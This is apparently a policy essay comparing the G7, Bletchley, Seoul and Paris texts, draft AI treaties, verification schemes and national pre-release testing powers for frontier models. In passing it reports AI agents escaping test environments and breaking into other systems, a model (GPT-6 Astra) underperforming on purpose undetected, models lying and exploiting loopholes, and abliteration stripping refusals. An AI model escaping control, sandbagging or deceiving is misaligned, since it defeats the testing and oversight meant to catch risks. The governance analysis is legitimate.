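The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued the Hiroshima code of conduct on 30 October 2023. It asks developers to identify and reduce risks before and after release, using both their own tests and independent ones. It also asks them to publish a report on each significant new model, with details of their safety evaluations. The code encourages developers to share information about risks with governments but sets no deadline, so a company could follow it without showing officials its test results before release.

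At the first AI safety summit, held in England in November 2023, ten countries, the EU and leading developers agreed on the Bletchley testing plan. Governments and companies would work together to test new models before and after release, particularly for risks to national security. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan supported the plan. China did not, although the day before it had signed the broader Bletchley Declaration, which gives developers a special responsibility for safety, including through testing. The plan didn't specify how long before release a company should provide a model, or what would happen if it refused.

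At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The companies promised to assess severe risks before releasing a model and, as appropriate, before and during training. Each company would define thresholds for intolerable risk and would not release a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

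This is the firmest promise in any of the five texts, and it resembles an approval requirement with the company as the regulator. The company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. Governments may contribute to the thresholds and receive details that the company withholds from the public, but only "as appropriate". The text singles out companies' home governments. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise by showing its results to the US government, and the Kenyan or British government would have no claim to see them.

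### How the wording changed in 2026

Finland, Norway and other governments backed a stronger text in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems that summer. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) mentions such incidents and makes three requests. Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should explore creating an international institution.

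The leaders asked companies to put the "mandatory" testing in their own protocols. A company can make a test mandatory for its staff, but it can also change the protocol. Only a legislature can make the test mandatory for the company, and the Call doesn't ask for legislation. It also doesn't require anyone to send the results to an authority or wait for an answer. In the terms used for national rules, this is a testing duty with outside evaluators, well short of a demonstration duty. The Call is still the clearest of the five texts on timing, because it requires a test before deployment.

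The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Call as part of the groundwork for cooperation but doesn't repeat its demand. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that are "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The standards apply throughout a model's life, under the authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Under a separate commitment, developers of frontier models will disclose known risks and support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

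Under the Call, a developer in a country with no standards for frontier models should test its next model before release and let outsiders examine it. Under the Paris text, only the commitment on independent evaluation would apply to that developer, because there are no national standards to comply with. If it usually gives outside testers three days with a model, it can argue that three days is consistent with its existing practice. The promise to comply with official standards also adds little in the EU, where developers already have to follow the AI Act.

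The promise could matter more where an authority recognises a voluntary standard. If a government endorsed a standard that required 20 working days of outside testing, companies that signed in Paris would have promised to comply with it strictly, even if no law required it. They could break that promise without penalty, and might dispute whether a safety institute counts as a "competent national authority". But other signatories would have a specific rule to cite against them.

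The Paris text goes further than the Call on some other matters. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model during training and internal use, stages that a check at release would miss. They acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by abliteration, a technique that alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, a subject that the Council of Europe's negotiators dropped from their convention. The signatories also agree to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, unless the findings are sensitive, and to create a public repository. The text sets no deadline for publication, so the findings could appear after a model's release.

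The wording changed slightly even after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "and verification". Neither version explains what anyone would verify. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks means of enforcement, and notes that the text contains no shared limits on risk.

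Nobody has published an account of the negotiations, so the reason for the weaker wording on testing is uncertain. One likely reason is that the Paris text needed companies' signatures, whereas the Call asked companies to act.

### Who signed and who did not

The two texts of 2026 have few countries in common. Only five of the 20 countries on the Finnish list of the Call's supporters also appear on the Dutch list for Paris.

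| Signatory | The Call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, Germany, Singapore, Spain and 11 other countries | Yes | No |
| European Commission | Yes | No |
| Britain, France, Japan, Sierra Leone | No | Yes |
| United States, China, India | No | No |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and five other companies | For political leaders only | Yes |
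| Google, Meta | For political leaders only | No |

Both lists could grow. The Call was still open to other leaders, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after the Finnish list appeared. The Canadian list for Paris had six countries on the first day, and the Dutch list then added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Canadian list includes Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, but the Dutch list does not. A country missing from the Paris list may still support such declarations. The United Arab Emirates, which supported the Call, joined a separate French declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

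The most important absences are the United States and China, where companies develop most frontier models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but his government did not sign and has its own voluntary accord with leading companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so the declaration covers some leading American developers. But only five of the 16 companies that made the original Seoul commitments are on the Dutch list, and none of the five is Chinese. Google and Meta, which promised in Seoul to withhold a model whose risks they could not control, did not sign in Paris. This does not cancel that promise, but it means they have made no new one on complying with national standards.

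A small group of signatories could still help if it included the countries where developers want to sell. Britain, France, Japan and Canada are large markets, and if each recognised the same testing standard, it would be cheaper for a company to run one set of tests for all of them. The declaration commits governments to working on common standards and methods, which is the first step towards a shared standard, but sets no date for finishing them.

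### Whether companies kept their earlier promises

The record on the earlier promises is mixed, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The most detailed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers eight related commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House from 2023 onwards. The first was to have systems tested inside and outside the company before release. The researchers wrote a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what each company had disclosed publicly.

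The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Companies did particularly badly on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers counted only public disclosures, so companies may have done more than their scores show, including on protecting weights. The results are still poor for a government deciding whether to rely on voluntary promises, because it cannot count on measures it has no way to confirm.

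The Seoul commitments included one promise that anyone could check, which was that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit in February 2025. The framework was to set out the company's thresholds and how it would respond if they were reached. Later that year, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, out of 20 that had signed. Publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company follows it.

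The promise to be open about individual models caused a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model in March 2025 and published its safety documentation only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. The text could not settle the dispute, because the commitments call for transparency without setting a deadline for reporting on each model. A rule requiring the report by the day of release would have settled it.

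In 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, began collecting companies' accounts of their own practices under the Hiroshima code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Their answers make it easier to compare how companies say they test their systems, but the OECD does not verify the answers.

Results under the Bletchley plan depended on what companies were willing to provide. The joint British and American tests of late 2024 went much as planned, but in September 2026 the British institute missed several major releases after the American government asked companies to keep models from it. Both governments had supported the plan, which did not cover such a request.

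A November 2026 report by AI100, a Stanford University project that periodically reviews AI's effects on society, found no progress in international talks on AI safety. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), the report says that summit declarations have neither legal force nor normative effect. It also blames the United States and China for treating AI as a competition they must win, and notes that discussions have moved from safety towards economic benefits.

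Declarations have some normative effect even though, as critics say, they lack legal force. Some practices that companies first adopted voluntarily have since become law. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks much like those promised in Seoul. A company that has already written one has less reason to fight a law requiring it. Declarations seem to work best as a way to try out practices before legislating them, and the companies that ignore them show legislators where a law is needed.

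### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants to agree on another text, the Manchester Compact, while it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 is a group of the largest economies, including the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the idea on 30 November 2026, after the AI Security Institute wrote to him that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it. Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

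The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles for the compact:

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

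None of the four principles mentions testing before release. The principle on independent experts comes closest. Burnham told MPs that these experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Experts inside a company could examine a model well before its release, but they would need a right to stay and a way to report what they found, and the principles provide neither.

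Byrne, an MP who questioned Burnham, doubted that the companies would accept such scrutiny. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now thought governments needed to intervene. People who support intervention in general might still oppose a particular rule, such as a minimum period for outside tests.

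The details may come from the AI Security Institute, which is to publish proposals for new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. If these standards included testing before release and national authorities then recognised them, the companies that signed in Paris would already have promised to comply. This is probably the quickest way for the two texts to create a real expectation of testing. It would not cover Google and Meta unless they signed too.

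Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used his chairmanship of the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis to strengthen financial regulation, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a summary of a Politico analysis. In 2009, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates standards that national regulators put into effect. A similar body for AI could agree on tests and leave each country to require them. However, every major country already had banking regulators with legal powers, while most countries have no equivalent for frontier models.

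The G20 also works by consensus, so any member can block the text. Enikos reports that Britain would have to overcome American reservations and accommodate China's ambitions while dealing with disagreements inside its own government and warnings from technology companies. The G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). A year is a short time to agree on tests, and the models they are meant for may be obsolete by then. A general commitment to human control would be easier to reach, but a company could claim to meet it without changing how it releases models.

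### The United Nations and the China-led organisation

The United Nations offers a wider forum with less power over companies. The General Assembly's resolution *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025) set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments in August 2025. The panel assesses evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and issued its preliminary report, *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), in July 2026. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can require a developer to test a model. The Security Council also met to discuss AI on 23 September, two days after the Call appeared.

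The leaders who supported the Call go further and ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed certain capability thresholds. Governments can't know that a model has crossed a threshold until someone has tested what it can do. If the developer tested only at release, states would be meeting about a model that the public already had. The institution would therefore need test results from before release, and an agreement on who must supply them.

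China has promoted a separate body, the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Unlike the declarations, its founding agreement is a treaty. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed it on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, among others. By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

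Official accounts of the agreement don't mention testing. The foreign ministry's summary says that the organisation will promote cooperation and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) that the agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. It lists three priorities for the organisation: helping developing countries build up their AI abilities, encouraging technical and industrial cooperation, and supporting the UN's role. It adds that membership will not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development. A duty to hold back models for testing would fit poorly with that assurance, so the agreement probably doesn't contain one.

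The organisation could still influence testing through technical standards. Its main functions include harmonising these standards and making AI systems work together, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a communications body whose members include several former Soviet states. The organisation's members might agree on how to measure a model's safety, for example, even if none of them had to require the measurement. If their methods differed from those the Paris signatories adopted, a developer selling in both groups of countries might have to test the same model twice, and officials would find the results harder to compare.

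Xinhua says that WAICO members remain free to cooperate with others, and Kazakhstan, a founding member, also supported the Call for mandatory testing. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Russia belong to both WAICO and the G20, so Britain will need their agreement if the Manchester Compact is to cover the whole G20.

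## Treaty proposals that would let governments stop a release

Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that go further than any declaration and would let a public authority stop a frontier model. None of these drafts binds any state. Most would control training as well as release, since preventing a model from being built also prevents its release. Some would let a developer proceed if it can show that its model is safe enough, while others would bar companies from building any model above a certain size, regardless of evidence that it is safe.

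### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues review others' proposals and then propose their own, which they call a conditional AI safety treaty. It would cover every model above a threshold of training computation, including government and military models. Safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would work only if both the United States and China joined.

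The developer of a covered model would face three audits. In the model audit, testers would run evaluations and try to make the model misbehave (red-teaming). A safety institute or another public body would do some of this testing itself, with access to the model's inner workings. It would test during development, at intervals the safety institutes approve, so the developer could not put off all testing until just before release.

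The security audit would examine how well the developer protects its weights, code and training data from theft. The governance audit would cover the developer's risk procedures, emergency plans and *safety culture*, the nuclear industry's term for staff treating safety as the overriding priority. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assesses safety culture at nuclear sites by reading documents and interviewing staff. Accredited private firms could do both audits, since such audits are routine in other dangerous industries and probably expose fewer secrets than a test of the model.

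The institutes could also demand a safety case showing that risks stay below numerical limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, aims for each reactor to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. No AI developer can yet calculate a comparable figure with confidence, so the institutes would at first have to rely mostly on the audits.

If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure its developer paused. The order would have to come from the developer's government, which would breach the treaty if it refused.

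The outline does not make clear what happens when test results are mixed. It says the institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the pause follows when they "determine" that it does. An institute with mixed results might reach neither conclusion. The developer would then have to wait under the first standard but could carry on under the second. Most evidence on frontier models is mixed, so many cases would depend on which standard applies.

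The institutes might also disagree with one another. For example, the American institute might clear an American model while the British and Japanese institutes object. The American institute would probably have had the deepest access to the model, but its government would also have the most to gain from approval. The outline has no voting rule to settle such a disagreement. It also refers only to pausing development, which would not stop a developer from releasing a finished model. A full treaty text would have to forbid release during the pause as well.

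### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries that had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would judge the models.

One proposal outlines standards based on three licences. The first would be for each frontier model. Before building the model, the developer would tell its national regulator how it planned to train it, on what data and on which computers, and either the developer or an outsider would evaluate the risks. The second would be for the company, and would depend on its security and its record of following the rules. The third would be for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed developers. Because the model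 licence covers deployment as well as development, a regulator could use it to hold back a release.

Certified countries would ban imports of goods made using AI from an uncertified country, and they could also stop selling AI chips to that country. If a country let its companies release untested models, certified countries would block those models and perhaps also cars designed with them. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, since customs officers cannot see which model was used to design a car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further to address this.

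Civil aviation shows how the incentive works. The International Civil Aviation Organization cannot punish the countries it audits, but the US aviation authority can ban a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of the organisation's standards. China and the EU have related rules. Any country that wants its planes to land in the largest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards.

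The authors also cite results, including a fall in civil aviation accidents worldwide from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even as passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft surely explain part of that fall. Their figures on money laundering are more relevant. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews countries' controls and publicly lists those with weak controls, and the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But those figures measure compliance, and a country can comply without catching many criminals.

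Treaties usually depend on states being willing to punish violators, but each state would rather leave that to others. Certification could avoid this problem if countries had to write the trade bans into their own law to qualify. Punishment would then be automatic unless a government acted to stop it. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack make the import ban one of the standards and suggest that a few major countries could start the system. The longer report acknowledges that the automatic version would be harder to launch and might unravel if an important market left.

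Certification's main weakness is that it cannot catch a single bad decision in time. A certified country's regulator might approve a dangerous model from the country's leading company, and the international body would discover this only at its next audit of the regulator, after the model's release.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres as well as countries. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, states without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced AI chips. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on goods, since chips are physical and few companies can make them. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

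### Drafts with an upper limit

Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty sets two thresholds, and anyone developing or using a model that falls between them must "show that they are following appropriate regulations and safeguards". Examples include security requirements, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. The draft does not specify who should receive this evidence or what happens if it is poor, so each state would have to decide. Because the lower threshold is very low and "using" is a broad term, a hospital with an ordinary chatbot might also have to show its safeguards.

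Above the upper threshold, the draft bans both civilian and military models. States would promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level and more advanced AI safely. A company could not escape the ban by proving that its own model was safe. States would also have to test emergency plans for stopping a training run or cutting off access to a model, which is useful because most drafts concentrate on unreleased models.

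Under the TAISC, a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, even a company with an excellent safety case would have to stop at the first threshold and leave larger models to the Joint AI Safety Laboratory. The laboratory would also research how to make AI safe.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others for a framework convention. Scholefield and colleagues report that the proposal lists nine possible protocols and sets limits by risk instead of computation. Evaluation results would determine whether a developer could continue developing a model or deploy it. If the risk were more than "tolerable", only an international joint laboratory could develop the model. If it were "unacceptable", nobody could develop it until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. The convention would therefore need an evaluator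 that rival governments trust to assess each model.

A joint laboratory would remove the pressure to beat competitors to market, but its models could be as dangerous as a company's, so it seems wiser to audit the laboratory too. The conditional treaty would do this, because it has no exemption for an international research institute.

### The case for stopping training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban the largest training runs, possibly for decades, and require approval and monitoring for medium-sized ones. Unlike Miotti's draft, it would let people keep using existing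 models.

They write that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and that governments refuse to accept far smaller risks from nuclear power. They also argue that developers cannot write good goals into a model, because training sets billions of numbers automatically and nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will act in a situation unlike its training. Models already lie to users and exploit loopholes despite their developers' efforts to prevent this.

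Scher and colleagues argue that a regulator cannot make a model safe by testing it. Nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so a rule that waits for a worrying test result may act only after a dangerous model exists. Governments would then have to control how people ran that model as well as how developers trained new ones. A better regulator would not help, because regulators and international standards bodies do not know how to align advanced AI with human values either. Scher and colleagues therefore want to limit computation, which inspectors can measure.

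Better algorithms would undermine that limit, so the agreement also restricts research. The authors cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, if inspectors had to monitor clusters of 16 chips today, they would have to monitor clusters of about five next year and single chips within three years. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The authors admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, and the ban is probably the hardest part of their plan to accept.

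*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from If Anyone Builds It, describes an approval process for medium-sized training runs. Before a run began, the government would send an international agency the training code and an estimate of the computation, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, though the agency could extend this period as often as it liked. The agency could also demand saved versions of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour.

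Even a halt would therefore use tests. Its supporters would stop a medium-sized model that tested badly, but they do not trust tests enough to permit a large model that tested well. The draft allows exceptions for technologies such as self-driving cars and medical technology if two-thirds of the agency's council agree.

| Proposal | What the developer must show, and to whom | Who decides | What follows a refusal |
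|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | Its model, security and governance to auditors, and perhaps a safety case to safety institutes | The institutes | Its government makes it pause |
| Trager and colleagues | Its plans and a risk evaluation to the national regulator | The national regulator | It gets no licence |
| Miotti, between the thresholds | Its safeguards, to a body that each state chooses | Each state | National law decides |
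| Bilge's TAISC, above the first threshold | Nothing would be enough | The treaty itself | Only the joint laboratory may build the model, and above the higher threshold nobody may |
| If Anyone Builds It, medium-sized runs | Code, data and planned computation to an international agency, through its government | The agency | The run cannot start, or must pause |
| If Anyone Builds It, large runs | Nothing would be enough without a special exception | The treaty, or two-thirds of the agency's council | The ban stands |

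### The reply from supporters of conditional release

Supporters of conditional release accept that tests cannot prove a model safe. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would not rely on tests alone, so a model with good scores could still fail because its developer had poor security or no plan for emergencies. The treaty could also start with familiar measures, such as security audits and tests by safety institutes, and adopt better methods as researchers develop them.

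Belfield adds that testing can help states agree. Critics of an international agency say that governments lack the shared view of AI's dangers that they had of nuclear weapons. He replies that evaluations will provide evidence of how dangerous AI is. Under a halt, by contrast, governments would have to give up a valuable technology before they had that evidence. He wants his proposed agency to promote frontier AI and spread its benefits as well as make it safe, which would give countries without large AI companies a reason to join.

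MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think the alternative is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up controlling it. They also reject the idea that a short pause would give AI enough time to solve the alignment problem. They argue that an AI capable of that work might already be one that people could not trust with it.

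The disagreement is largely about whether officials would see clear warning signs while they could still act. Events in 2026 support both sides. There were warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI did not act on them in time. GPT-6 Astra can also do badly on purpose without being caught, which is the kind of failure MIRI's researchers fear.

A conditional treaty seems the better place to start, provided that an unclear test result means a pause. Governments would give up much less if the danger turned out to be small, and they would set up the inspectorates and chip registers that a halt would need. MIRI's own plan would introduce its agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. But if MIRI's researchers are right that dangerous abilities can appear suddenly, governments would have to move through the early stages quickly.

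### How states would check one another

The simplest check is for safety institutes to share their results. This would satisfy allies, but a rival would want to know whether a government had declared all its models. Scholefield and colleagues rank ways of finding out by feasibility. Customs and financial records come first, because they show who is buying chips. Remote monitoring comes next, since large data centres use a lot of power and give off heat that satellites can detect. Inspections are harder to arrange, and monitoring devices inside chips still need research.

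These methods work best together. Chip makers could report their sales, and cloud companies could report how much computation each customer used. If a country's declared data centres held far fewer chips than it had bought, inspectors would know to look for the rest. MIRI's researchers doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. The researchers want intelligence agencies and police to help find existing chips.

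*If Anyone Builds It* gives the most detailed rules. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 advanced chips into a declared site. The limit is measured in Nvidia H100s, 16 of which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would update their register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors at the declared sites could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the work to check that the owner had described it honestly.

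A cluster at the 16-chip limit can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Even at full speed, it would need two years to reach the draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10²², the level at which a government must report a run in advance. The limit would therefore protect the ban fairly well, but it would do much less to ensure that developers reported medium-sized runs.

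Inspectors also have to tell training apart from ordinary use, since the same chips do both. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be being used for an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing. Another option is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, which hampers large training runs more than answering users' questions.

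Under the draft from If Anyone Builds It, a country that suspects another of cheating could request a *challenge inspection*. The agency's council would have to approve each one by a majority, and the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. An operator could delete the records of a training run in that time, though it couldn't move a large data centre. Both countries would have to accept the inspectors, so the agency would keep lists of approved people to prevent delays. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

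Research is harder to check than chips. MIRI's researchers suggest interviewing scientists, protecting whistleblowers and using intelligence agencies. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The related draft would also let the agency monitor where these people work and travel, which many democracies would find hard to accept.

*Treaty-Following AI* describes intrusive monitoring as one of the main obstacles to agreements on AI agents. It proposes that states design their agents to refuse instructions that would breach a treaty. Such agents might reduce the need for inspectors, but other states would still have to verify that the agents behaved as promised, and testing cannot yet guarantee that.

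### What a state would face for breaking the treaty

The conditional treaty leaves enforcement to its member states and has no fixed list of penalties. The proposal is more optimistic about rewards, especially trade and a share in the benefits of AI, and cites research which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include a means of enforcement. That finding favours certification and Belfield's chip agreement, because a state that broke their rules would lose markets or hardware.

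Miotti and Wasil propose that states report suspected builders of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council. The United States and China, where most frontier models come from, each have a veto there, so the council could not act against either country. Trager and colleagues also consider the Security Council process too slow and too political for a technology that changes this fast.

Under the draft from If Anyone Builds It, the agency's council could order extra monitoring, make a state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a state could take "Protective Actions", even against a country that had never joined the treaty. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The draft justifies them by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack that has occurred, and lawyers disagree about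 how far it permits force beforehand. The threat would be more believable against a weak state than a nuclear power, because striking a nuclear power could start a war.

None of these penalties could undo a release. If a government let a company publish the weights of a model that safety institutes had rejected, the loss of chips would hinder only the next model. In practice, only the developer's own government could stop a particular release. Other states could only threaten to penalize that government if it allowed the release.

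### Secrets, armies and countries outside the treaty

Inspections can spread the technology they are supposed to control. According to Trager and colleagues, some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, and the risk would be greater with AI, since an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. They propose that only national regulators examine companies. The international body would still need to know something about the latest methods to set good standards. It could follow the IAEA, which accepts intelligence from governments but shows it to very few staff, who sign confidentiality agreements. This secrecy protects the developer but makes it harder for rivals to believe the result.

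The conditional treaty, Miotti's draft and MIRI's agreement would all cover military AI, but the certification proposal leaves it out because its authors expect arms control to be slower and harder, and because private companies lead the field. National laws often leave it out too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it examined. Governments often do not publish their rules for these areas, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist.

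A treaty that only controlled public release could probably still work with a military exemption, because criminals would not be able to download a model that only an army could use. The same exemption would defeat a halt on development, since a secret government project is among the main things a halt is supposed to prevent.

Countries outside the treaty are a problem for both approaches. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the two countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. A treaty on release would have another gap, because a developer in a non-member state could publish its weights online, and an import ban wouldn't stop people from downloading them.

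The United States and China signed neither of the 2026 declarations, so they seem unlikely to accept inspections soon. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for the agreement they propose. The campaign group PauseAI would start with the United States and China and then bring in the EU. A club of allies could begin sooner because its members already trust one another with sensitive information. They could agree on tests and recognise each other's results, although countries left out would have less reason to respect the club's decisions.

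### What the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties show

The draft treaties draw heavily on arms control, which shows that rivals can accept limits and inspections. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, and most historians would agree that fewer countries have nuclear weapons because of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites.

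The nuclear comparison is weakest on inspecting the leading powers, which an AI treaty would have to do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections verify the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers also had a common interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else, whereas the United States and China are competing over AI, and each might welcome inspections as a way to study the other's companies. Critics also object that AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or count as they do uranium. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of training, which needs huge amounts of equipment and power. His reply supports checks during training better than checks on copies already in circulation.

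Both weapons treaties have also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea left it and did the same. Inspectors learnt of Iraq's secret nuclear sites only after the Gulf War of 1991. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, but international investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017. That treaty lets members request challenge inspections, but none did in its first 25 years. For a treaty on release, a few violations might be tolerable, as they have been with these weapons. MIRI's researchers cannot accept even a few, because they believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

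Chemical weapons were also easier to give up, because they had little commercial value and governments could ban them while leaving the rest of the chemical industry alone. The models that an AI treaty would stop are often their developers' most profitable products. A ban on all of them would meet much more resistance than a rule that let a developer sell a model once it passed an audit.

The IAEA took decades to become as intrusive as it is now. It began work in 1957, 13 years before the non-proliferation treaty came into force, and its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Belfield sees this as a reason to begin with modest checks and extend them. But reactors took years to build. If an AI agency developed at the same speed, developers would release dozens of new models to the public before the agency could inspect most of them.

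## How national authorities review models before release today

A treaty on testing would depend on national bodies to examine the models, and their powers differ widely. China's internet regulator can block a chatbot's public release in China until it is satisfied with the tests. The American and British institutes that know most about frontier models can only ask developers for access.

| Jurisdiction | Main body | What it can demand before release | Can it block a release? |
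|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Security Agency and CAISI | Nothing, but developers may offer access | No |
| California | Attorney General | A public report by the day of release | No, but it can sue afterwards |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Test results, documents and access to the service | Yes, for services offered to the Chinese public |
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Nothing, but developers may offer access | No |
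| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Nothing, though the government has proposed a law | No |

### From compulsory reports to a voluntary window in the United States

The federal government once required developers to report their test results. President Biden's executive order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 4.2 required companies developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. The department would therefore have known about a model before training finished, but the order set no deadline tied to release and gave the department no power to stop a release.

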